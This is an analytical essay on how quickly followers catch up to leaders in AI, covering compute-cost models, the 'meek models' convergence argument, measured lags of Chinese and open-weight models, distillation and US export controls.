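
The United States tried to make its nuclear lead last by negotiating an agreement. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under an international body linked to the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the communist countries would have been outvoted. It also had its own bomb project under way and expected to catch up soon, so it had less reason to accept terms that would have left it permanently behind.

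The Soviet Union's lead in space was too short and too narrow to give it control. FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) describes Sputnik, the first satellite, as a civilian project that also demonstrated technology for intercontinental nuclear war. The demonstration alarmed the United States and drew it into a larger race.

### What the record can predict

Capable rivals that were determined to catch up with the leading country in a technology usually did so within about five years, even when that country tried to stop them. Most other countries took decades or never tried. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, more than 80 years after the first test. For AI, this suggests that at least one serious rival is likely to stay within a few years of the leading country, as Chinese models have so far stayed within a few years of American ones. It also suggests that most countries will not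 build frontier systems of their own.

The six short lags are weaker evidence for this prediction than they might seem. The same two superpowers came first and second in every race, so the six results are not independent. It is also easy to call a rival "capable and determined" only after it has succeeded. A better test would use factors visible beforehand, such as a rival's spending, its supply of essential materials and whether its government treats the project as urgent. Using these factors, one could have predicted the Soviet bomb in 1946 more confidently than a Soviet Moon landing in 1966.

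The dates of first tests are also a poor measure of how much capability each side had. When the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949, the United States already had well over 100. Similarly, a poor country can get telephones soon after a rich one but have far fewer of them for decades. If the same happens with AI, a rival might match the leader's best model within months but be able to run far fewer copies of it.

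## What cheaper computing does to leaders and followers in AI

AI developers that are behind can spy, copy or hire, as followers in other fields do, but they can also wait for training to get cheaper. A model's abilities depend heavily on the compute used to train it. Every year the same result takes less compute, and each unit of compute costs less. Training a program to correctly label 93% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

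### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) cite these prices in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and build a simple model around them. In their model, better chips let developers buy more computing operations per dollar, and better algorithms let them get more performance from a given number of operations. Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which benefits the largest investor as well as everyone else.

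In one example, three developers with constant budgets work towards an unnamed "Capability X" that none of them can afford at first. The original example has no figures, so the ones here are invented. A large investor has $100 million, a smaller company has $1 million, an individual has $10,000, and costs fall 100-fold at each step.

| Step | Cost of Capability X | Who can train a model with it | What the large investor's budget would have cost at the starting prices |
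|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | Nobody | $100 million |
| 1 | $100 million | The large investor | $10 billion |
| 2 | $1 million | The smaller company too | $1 trillion |
| 3 | $10,000 | All three | $100 trillion |

By step 3 everyone has Capability X, but the large investor still has 10,000 times the individual's compute. So the next new capability, useful or dangerous, will probably appear in the large investor's models first.

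The lag in this model depends only on the budgets and how fast costs fall. If costs fall by a factor *g* each year and the follower's budget is *R* times smaller, the follower catches up to the leader's current level in ln *R* / ln *g* years. With costs falling 3.9-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is 1.7 years behind, and one with a ten-thousandth is 6.7 years behind. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

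A constant lead is worth less when there is nothing valuable left to discover. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field has almost no room to improve while followers catch up. A lead is worth more in direct contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, where the side with a slightly better model may take most of the reward.

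Good evidence supports the access effect below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues identified the smallest training runs by major developers that reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. The compute required fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. But on a logarithmic scale, methods particular to one company contributed about as much to the 50-fold fall as progress shared across the field, so a follower that only waited would have received roughly half of it.

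*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, adds a reason to expect followers to do better than the simple account suggests. Algorithmic progress may lower the cost of existing capabilities faster than it produces new ones. For example, distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, helps more with reproducing a capability than with creating a new one.

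Pilz and colleagues note that real budgets change over time. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, over 20 times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. When the leader's budget grows faster than the follower's, *R* grows and so does the lag. But a leader that publishes its model's parameters removes the lag for that model at once, however little money its followers have.

### The argument that small budgets catch up

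Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that capabilities can converge even as the lag grows, because each further increase in compute achieves less. They think models on small fixed budgets ("meek" models) will approach the best ones even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially.

Their argument uses a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The equation linking loss to compute is

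*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

*L* is the loss, and *C* is the number of operations used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. The 1.7 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The other term is the avoidable loss, and the exponent, 0.155, determines how quickly it falls as compute grows. Ten times as much compute removes only 30% of the avoidable loss.

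Gundlach and colleagues assume that chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for everyone. A developer with a fixed budget therefore gets 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations, the equation gives:

| Year | Leader's budget | Leader's avoidable loss | Avoidable loss on a fixed $1,000 | Difference |
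|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.249 | 0.450 | 0.201 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The difference first grows and then shrinks. If *a* is the yearly growth factor of the follower's effective compute, *b* is the leader's and α is the exponent, the difference peaks after

ln(ln *b* / ln *a*) / (α × ln(*b* / *a*)) years,

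which is 3.3 years here. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the peak would come after about nine years. The leader can't really keep this up for 20 years, since its budget would by then be about as large as the annual output of the world economy. This matters less than one might expect. When Gundlach and colleagues stopped the growth in spending after five years, the difference in loss hardly changed, because the leader was already gaining little from extra compute.

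The same numbers look very different by other measures. The follower's avoidable loss is 7 times the leader's in year 10 and about 50 times in year 20, so the ratio keeps widening. The lag grows too. In year 10 the follower has reached only the leader's level of year 5, and it won't reach the leader's year-10 level until year 19. The argument that small budgets catch up is therefore an argument about differences in level, and only differences in level. (Actual followers have often been less than a year behind, but they also raise their budgets and copy.)

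Gundlach and colleagues give two reasons to think that a small difference in loss means a small difference in things people care about. First, scores on MMLU, an older version of the same exam, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the leader's advantage on the exam also grows and then shrinks. Second, they calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The amount is 2.65 tokens divided by the difference in loss, which comes to 13 tokens in year 3 and about 220 in year 20. The models therefore become harder to tell apart, but even in year 20 the observer would need only a long paragraph of text.

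### How the choice of metric decides the answer

A year later, all three researchers joined a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), in which the conclusion depends on how one measures capability. Fogelson and colleagues compare the same two developers and call a metric "meek" if the difference between them on it shrinks to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it does not.

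Every metric with an upper limit is meek. An exam score, for example, cannot exceed 100%, so as both developers' compute grows, their scores rise towards the same limit and the difference between them has to vanish, even if one developer spends vastly more. The proof assumes only that more compute never lowers performance and that both developers are on the same curve relating compute to performance. It applies to any technology that meets those conditions, so the result is not specific to AI.

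If a metric has no upper limit, whether the gap widens or closes depends on how fast the metric rises with compute. The dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In the example above, the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by 2.64 a year for the leader and 1.37 for the follower, so the gap widens forever on a metric proportional to it. Taking the logarithm again turns the ratio of these rates into a difference, and the gap settles at ln(2.64 / 1.37), or 0.66. Leaving aside some irregular curves, the gap closes only on metrics that rise more slowly than this double logarithm. Very few metrics would rise that slowly, since going from 10^20 to 10^40 operations raises the double logarithm by only 0.69.

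Many common metrics with a limit have a close relative without one:

| The gap closes | The gap persists |
|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | "Nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99% and so on) |
| Share of games won against a given opponent | Playing strength, in a game with no draws and room to improve |
| Success rate on tasks of a fixed length | Length of task completed half the time |

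For instance, a developer needs about 90 times as much compute to halve its error rate. At the growth rates above, the leader halves its error rate every 1.7 years and the fixed-budget developer every 3.3 years. Both error rates approach zero, so the difference between them does too. But the leader still cuts its error rate tenfold in about half the time the other developer takes.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the last pair with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The two developers start level with GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader's horizon then doubles every seven months, and the follower, on a fixed budget, moves along the same curve at 55% of the speed. Their published formulas give:

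| Years after the start | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 154,000 hours | 250 hours | 99.997% | 99.1% |

After 12 years, the success rates are less than one percentage point apart, while the horizons differ by a factor of about 600. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Seven months is the average doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025, and if doubling were faster, the results in every row would come sooner.

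The right metric depends on the user's purpose. A programmer who checks an AI's work every hour will eventually be satisfied with the cheap model, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible project will always prefer the expensive one. Even the difference between the two success rates in the last row could matter to some users. The follower fails about one task in 116 and the leader about one in 29,000. A person delegating ten tasks a week would barely notice the difference, but a company running a million a day would.

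Chess engines have already converged in their ability to beat humans. Any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, so people who only want to beat humans don't need a better engine, although the strongest engine still wins tournaments between engines. Some dangerous capabilities may also require only a fixed level of performance. If a model only has to be good enough to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, restricting a rival's access to chips would delay the capability but not prevent it.

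*Meek Models*, by Gundlach and colleagues, reports that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro. That exam has a maximum score, so some convergence was bound to appear eventually. In the paper's comparison by model size instead of price, the data were sparse, and the gap seemed constant or growing.

### Small errors in long tasks

A time horizon has no upper limit because small differences in reliability multiply over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes *H* steps with probability *p*^*H*. The length it can complete with probability *s* is therefore

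*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model that is 99% accurate at each step completes a 69-step task half the time. A model that is 99.9% accurate at each step completes a 693-step task half the time. On an exam with one-step questions, the two models would score less than one percentage point apart.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models stay accurate over more turns of a task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the seven, with 32 billion parameters, was right less than half the time by turn 15. Larger models consistently stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size showed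 no sign of diminishing.

The experiment supports the objection to judging models by loss or short exams, but it tested at most four sizes in each model family, too few to establish how the advantage grows. The formula also underestimates models that can find and correct their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors, and that making the models larger did not fix this. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have the problem. Followers can adopt that technique too, so part of the leader's advantage on long tasks may come from methods that spread rather than from compute.

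Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared METR's time horizon with training compute in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families. Each doubling of compute multiplied the horizon by a roughly constant factor, which was similar in both families. If this holds generally, the ratio between two developers' horizons will keep growing for as long as their compute diverges. The evidence is limited because the researchers inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and the curve flattened somewhat at the top. In their forecasting model, the leader's progress is also proportional to the growth of its compute. Under OpenAI's own projections of slower compute growth, AI models reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

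Horizons could also stop being a useful way to compare models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which describes METR's method, points out that a general AI able to complete tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon even if its abilities were limited. If a follower reached that point a few years after the leader, their horizons would be the same, but the leader's model might still be faster or better at research.

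### Compute at the time of use

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts, which uses more compute per question. Gundlach and colleagues assume that doubling compute for training and halving compute for use, or the reverse, leaves performance unchanged. If so, spending on use has the same diminishing returns as spending on training. Gundlach and colleagues' study of algorithmic progress cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times as much training compute. At the growth rates above, that is about 10 months of progress for the leader and 20 months for the fixed-budget developer.

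Fogelson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a single task. Repeated attempts raise benchmark scores only up to a limit. In board games, extra thinking time eventually stopped helping, and even on METR's time horizon measure, the returns to extra thinking time have so far diminished sharply. So a rich user gains less and less by spending more on one question.

But a developer with 1,000 times as much compute could also run 1,000 times as many copies of an equally good model, and there is no obvious limit to the number of tasks they could complete. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much this advantage is worth economically, which is a serious gap in the case for convergence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders might run many copies to defend against attacks from weaker models.

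People who only want to use AI catch up much faster than those who want to build it. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, a user can afford a model ten times as large. Under the usual rule that training data should grow in proportion to model size, that model would also have been trained on ten times as much data, using 100 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues take a ninefold annual fall in the price of use and assume that training algorithms also improve 2.8-fold a year. The training compute behind the model a user can afford then grows 227-fold a year (9² × 2.8), compared with 14-fold at the frontier. They acknowledge that this counts some progress twice. Even at a much lower rate, the user could soon afford the leader's own model, provided the leader was willing to sell access to it.

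### When leaders change what models learn

The equation for loss describes a model that learns to predict a fixed body of human writing, and the limit of 1.7 applies only to that objective. Leading developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and train models on data written by other models. A model trained in these ways could learn skills that no human text contains. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument applies to such models.

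Followers can adopt a new objective once they know what it is, so the leader's advantage from it may not last. But each new objective starts a new curve, on which the leader's advantage grows before it shrinks. In the worked example, it grows for 3.3 years. A leader that found an important new objective every two or three years, and kept each one secret at first, could spend most of its time widening its lead.

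Average loss can also hide important skills even if the objective stays the same. If one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, a model that cuts its loss on those tokens from 5 to zero lowers its average loss by 0.0005, far less than the difference of 0.012 in year 20 of the example. Such differences in skill matter most in contests, where an opponent will look for situations that a model handles badly.

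Better algorithms may not help everyone equally either. The 2.8-fold annual improvement comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found little sign that the gains depended on scale. But Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments on Transformers and LSTMs that suggest the gains did depend on scale. They estimate that for training runs of 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, or 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, the fixed-budget developer would need 7 years instead of 3.3 to halve its avoidable loss. The delay would probably be shorter for the $1,000 budget, which buys 10,000 times as many operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a better algorithm adds nothing unless the developer has enough compute to exploit it. A developer already limited by its compute would then gain only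 from cheaper chips, and would take 13 years to halve its avoidable loss.

Fogelson and colleagues reply that none of this prevents convergence on metrics with an upper limit. Leaders may keep their best methods secret or gain more than followers from the public ones, but followers will still approach that limit as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. The reply is correct about the long run, but the theorem puts no bound on how long convergence takes. Convergence in thirty years would do little to reassure a government worried that a rival might use a three-year lead.

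## How close the followers are in AI

The closest followers in AI are usually less than a year behind the leaders, although they have far fewer chips and much less money. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget that only waited for computing to become cheaper would be 1.7 years behind.

### Measured lags

Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no model was significantly better. The open-weight models lagged by four months on average, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

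The lag depends on how strictly one defines catching up. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results and counts an open-weight model as level with an older model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch instead required it to score higher in the main estimate, the average lag would be six months.

The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November, so Kimi K2.6 was roughly where the frontier had been five to eight months earlier.

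American companies have developed every model at the frontier of the index since 2023. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag for open-weight models may be shorter because some American companies also publish them.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers two Chinese open-weight models. One of them, GLM-5.2 from the company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI has fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. Its tests of open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had found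 a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on a wider range of skills in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It had already tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The Decoder reports in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* that Lyptus Research compared models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later comparisons, one of which tests how well models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

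| Source | What it compares with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, 2026, in The Decoder | Open-weight models, length of hacking task | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, tests of April 2026, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models, furniture assembly | 7 months |
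| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

A trend is hard to find in these results because the models, tests and definitions all differ. UK AISI's estimates of the lag fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's estimate for open-weight models rose slightly. Nearly all the estimates for 2026 are between four and eight months. Late in 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* still used seven months as its starting point for the Chinese lag.

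### How often the leader changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023. In February 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and by June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead since GPT-4's, a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

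People who expect capability to spread predict frequent changes of this kind. But the count covers models rather than companies, so it probably includes cases in which a company overtook itself, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro outscored its GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. The lead has also stayed within one country and a small group of companies that has not grown much, though no single company has moved far ahead of its nearest rivals. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China.

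### Why the lags may mislead

A lag usually measures the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, stresses that this differs from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The second can be much longer just after the leader has made a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability. A follower that stayed four to seven months behind the old trend would need 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview.

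General ability shows a similar pattern. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 only 3.4 months after the first closed model reached that level. By then, however, the best closed model scored 60.

**Public tests.** Developers can tune a model to tests they have already seen. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of test matters:

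| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Turning software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% |

PortBench is the only one of these tests that CAISI keeps private, and it has the widest gap. That fits the suspicion that GLM-5.2's developer tuned it to public tests. But ExploitBench is public and also has a wide gap, so part of the explanation must be that easier tests leave the better model little room to score higher. *How far behind are open models?* compares larger sets of tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that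 private tests might overstate the gap, because people who run them often use outside companies to host the open-weight model, and a badly configured host can make the model perform worse.

People would prefer the best American model's answer to the best Chinese model's about 56% of the time, based on the models' March 2026 ratings on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464, a difference of 2.7%. That percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut it to 1.6% without changing any votes. Some reports give a similar figure of about 3% for the gap between American and Chinese models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) calls this the lowest on record.

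The trend on such a scale is more informative. Scientific American (2025) reports that the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model fell from about 12% to 5% between early 2024 and early 2025. Voters found it harder to tell the best models apart, though this may be because their questions were too easy.

**Differences between skills.** In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in Arena's test of front-end coding, which means writing the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said it had reset the AI race overnight. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's software, Kimi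 K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, which the best American models managed 20 times on average. The assessment included only a few tests, but the differences were large.

**Unreleased models.** Companies can use a model internally for months before anyone outside can test it. ChinaTalk argues that American developers hold back their best models longer than Chinese developers do. Its author personally estimates that this adds two months to the American lead, but nobody outside the companies can check that figure.

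**Restricted access.** Developers can also withhold some of a model's abilities from most users. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* explains that in August 2026 only approved users could use the full hacking abilities of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which no open-weight model had matched. In September, OpenAI also limited the full cyber abilities of its new GPT-6 Astra to a small group. Most people are therefore further from the frontier than comparisons of models suggest.

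These restrictions give people who defend computer systems more time, but they do not stop followers' models from becoming dangerous. Epoch's researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Followers' models can also be much cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

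### Who has the chips and the money

AI compute and investment are far less evenly distributed than test scores. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, 7.5 times as much as four large Chinese companies. Private investment in AI was 23 times as high in the United States as in China in 2025, though this leaves out Chinese government funds.

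The six leading Chinese AI companies also trail in revenue, together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Investors nevertheless valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, about nine times its value when it listed in Hong Kong that January. A follower with small sales may therefore still be able to raise money.

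Epoch's estimates of the compute used to train individual models show how little these differences have affected the scores:

| Model | Released | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Score on the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, United States) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, United States) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
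| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with roughly 1% of the compute, six and a half months later. Epoch labels the two American compute figures speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference. The figures cover only each model's own training, so they leave out failed experiments and, if a developer trained its model on another model's answers, the compute used to train that other model.

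Followers in AI have stayed close behind the leaders even though inputs are concentrated, partly because even a large advantage in compute gives only a short lead when everyone's compute is growing fast. IFP estimated from past results that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. That is still almost twice the measured lag, so followers must also be gaining something from the leaders.

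### How followers catch up

ChinaTalk applies Bostrom's cycling comparison to Chinese developers, who can skip much of the research that the leader had to pay for. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives research costs as the main reason AI companies do not yet make a profit, so skipping research saves a lot of money.

Know-how spreads from AI companies much as it does from other firms. Researchers publish papers, gossip and change employers, and outsiders can reconstruct a method from public hints. Epoch AI compares the effect of one company's breakthrough on the others to that of the first four-minute mile on other runners. China has plenty of people who can reconstruct methods this way. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree there, and that a growing number stay to work.

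Followers can also buy what the leaders bought, later and for less. Developers pay specialist suppliers for training data and for practice environments in which a model learns by trial and error. ChinaTalk suggests that a company willing to wait a few months might get the same material for a tenth of the price. The leaders also gain from their followers, since they can read about Chinese efficiency improvements, but according to ChinaTalk, far more innovations come from the American side.

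Open weights spread capability fastest, because anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model on the day it is released. Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models this way. A developer in another country therefore need not be much further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model is, even if it could never have trained such a model itself. Someone with only a personal computer is further behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the frontier.

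**Training on a leader's outputs.** American companies worry most about competitors catching up through distillation, which means training models to imitate theirs. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture.

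IFP estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead, based on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's published experiments with its R1 model. According to a source quoted in SBS News' *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, a South Korean report, an internal DeepSeek estimate had the company's lag growing to nine months, from between three and six, if American companies blocked distillation completely. That would make distillation worth three to six months, which is similar to IFP's estimate, though neither is well documented.

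American companies have made distillation harder. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide the full reasoning behind their models' answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from the companies. ChinaTalk gives reasons to doubt that the problem is solved. Resellers offer access to the models through foreign accounts. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models learned well from the reconstructions. When a model writes software, the customer has to see the code and many of the steps, and a follower can check the code by running it.

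### How fast training gets cheaper for followers

Better algorithms let followers reproduce an old result with less compute, but researchers disagree widely about how much less. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed falls about 2.8-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate more than 20 times as high. For each of a series of capability levels, it identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by an average of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or by half about every two months.

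The average depends on weights that the author chose by judgement, and some levels gave gains of only 16- to 26-fold. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought those figures were more reasonable and 60-fold was too high. They also thought the usual estimate of about 3-fold was too low, because it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out distillation and everything else developers do to a model afterwards. According to Epoch AI, relaxing the assumptions behind such estimates could change some of them by almost a factor of ten.

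The size of these gains affects how much of the followers' success needs another explanation. Suppose a follower has a sixteenth of the leader's compute, and that both developers' compute grows 5-fold a year, the rate assumed for the leader in *Meek Models*. If both also benefit from the same algorithmic gains, the lag is:

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 13 months |
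| 16-fold | 8 months |
| 26-fold | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months |

At 2.8-fold, the result matches IFP's 13 months, and something like distillation has to account for the other six months. At 26-fold, the calculation gives the measured lag on its own. Distillation could still matter in that case, because some of the efficient models behind the high estimates may have learned from a leader's outputs. The high estimates would then count distillation as algorithmic progress, and followers' training would get cheaper more slowly if American companies succeeded in blocking it.

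### Export controls

The United States is trying to lengthen China's lag by limiting sales of advanced chips, and so compute. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it has an interest in tighter controls.

The large difference in compute comes partly from the controls and partly from Chinese companies spending much less. If the 7.5-fold difference in planned investment would exist without the controls, it explains nearly three-quarters of the 16-fold difference in compute on a logarithmic scale, which leaves a factor of about two for the controls. At the growth rates in the first row of the table, a factor of two is a lag of three or four months. This rough calculation could understate the effect of the controls, since Chinese companies might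 invest more if they could buy the chips they want.

Years of export controls have had no obvious effect on the measured lags. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average since 2023, and the estimates for 2026 are close to that. The lag might have been shorter without the controls, but there is no comparable country exempt from them to compare with China.

Until recently, Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires overseas data centres to get a licence before providing large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). SBS News reports that Moonshot has already withdrawn from a $150 million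 deal to use Nvidia's most advanced chips in Indonesia.

The early evidence on the rule comes mostly from unnamed sources. They told Reuters that Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and that the new rule could delay it until 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would affect smaller updates sooner, while limits on compute would matter more for the large training runs behind new flagship models.

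A company that releases models less often has a longer average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. Suppose a company is five months behind whenever it releases a model, and the leaders advance steadily. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows to 11 months before each release and averages eight. If it releases one every 12 months, its lag grows to 17 months and averages 11. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller, because other companies release models in between. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.4 in late November by improving an existing model, and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

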